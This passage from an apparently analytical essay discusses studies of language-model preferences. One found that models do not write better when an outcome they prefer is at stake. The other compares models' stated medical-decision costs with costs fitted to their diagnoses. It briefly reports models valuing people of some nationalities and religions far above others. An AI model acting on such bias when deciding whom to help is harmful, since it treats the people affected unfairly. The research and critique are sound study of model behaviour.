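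The researchers recorded preferences in the usual way, by fitting utilities to forced choices between pairs of outcomes. They then told each model that it was writing for a competition and that winning would bring about an outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

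None of the seven models reliably wrote better on any of the four tasks when the outcome at stake was one it preferred. Larger differences in utility did not help either. Each additional unit raised the win rate by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.0. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake.

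This null result is more informative than the one for agents because the researchers also showed that their method could detect a change. Telling the models to try harder improved their work on all four tasks, so they had room to improve and the panel could detect it. Harmful outcomes, such as funding research on weapons that target ethnic groups, made the writing worse overall, so the stated outcome must have affected the writing at least sometimes. The reasoning traces rarely contained signs of suspicion that the competition was fake.

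Some doubts remain because developers train models to follow instructions, and an exhortation to try harder is an instruction. Naming an outcome only states a fact about the situation, so a model might work at its usual standard for every user unless told otherwise. Counting only unanimous verdicts could also hide small improvements, because judges on a panel are more likely to disagree about them.

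The researchers conclude that forced choices don't identify desires that motivate behavior, that we should assume models lack such desires until there is evidence for them, and that troubling preferences found this way are probably not a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for effort on writing tasks. The last goes too far, because a model can act on a preference through its choices as well as its effort. The researchers themselves again found that models valued people of some nationalities and religions far above others. If a hospital or charity asked such a model whom to help first, the bias could do harm even if it didn't affect how hard the model works.

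The result also has different implications for each account of who has the preferences. An interpretationist loses one of the main reasons for including desires in the best theory, since desires normally explain effort. For an economist, the utility function still summarizes the choices it was derived from but doesn't extend to effort. The assistant-character view can explain the result most easily, because a conscientious professional does equally good work for every client. But it could have explained the opposite result almost as easily, since people also work harder for causes they love, so the experiment is not much evidence for this view.

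### Describing its own goals

Something that has preferences might also be able to state them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In one session, a model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers recorded one decision per case and fitted a random utility model to the decisions across cases.

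Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, a positive diagnosis has an expected penalty of 1 − p and a negative one has an expected penalty of 5p. To minimize the expected penalty, a decision-maker should diagnose the illness when p is above 50 percent, rule it out when p is below 10 percent and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards, searching for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probability estimates. They compared these with the model's stated penalties.

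The table shows how often a model's decision was best under each set of costs. For the last column, the decision prompt included the model's own probability estimate, and the researchers refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
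| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The reported costs predicted decisions poorly. Models often rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison favors the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and fitted costs can match that behavior by giving deferral a cost near zero. If a model defers in 80 percent of cases, a rule that always defers predicts 80 percent of its decisions correctly, whatever the model's goals. Neither point explains why the reported costs did so badly in absolute terms. Random guessing among the three actions would have matched a third of the decisions.

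The meaning of this failure depends on whose preferences the data describe. If the preferences belong to the deployed system or the assistant character, the model has poor knowledge of its own goals, as people often do. If each conversation is a separate agent, the agent that reported the costs was describing decisions made by other agents. Yamin and colleagues also asked for the costs after showing the model a specific case, but without asking for a diagnosis. They could ask for the costs in the same conversation, right after a decision, though the model might then infer an answer from the decision it had just written.

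The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. Including a probability made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The researchers predicted how much supplying the true probability would improve decisions if the model's costs stayed the same. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at −0.26. Using costs refitted to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, though refitting to those decisions favors a higher correlation. Information that should have changed only the models' beliefs thus seems to have changed their apparent goals as well. The fitted costs describe the model under a particular prompt, so attributing them to the weights alone would be a mistake.
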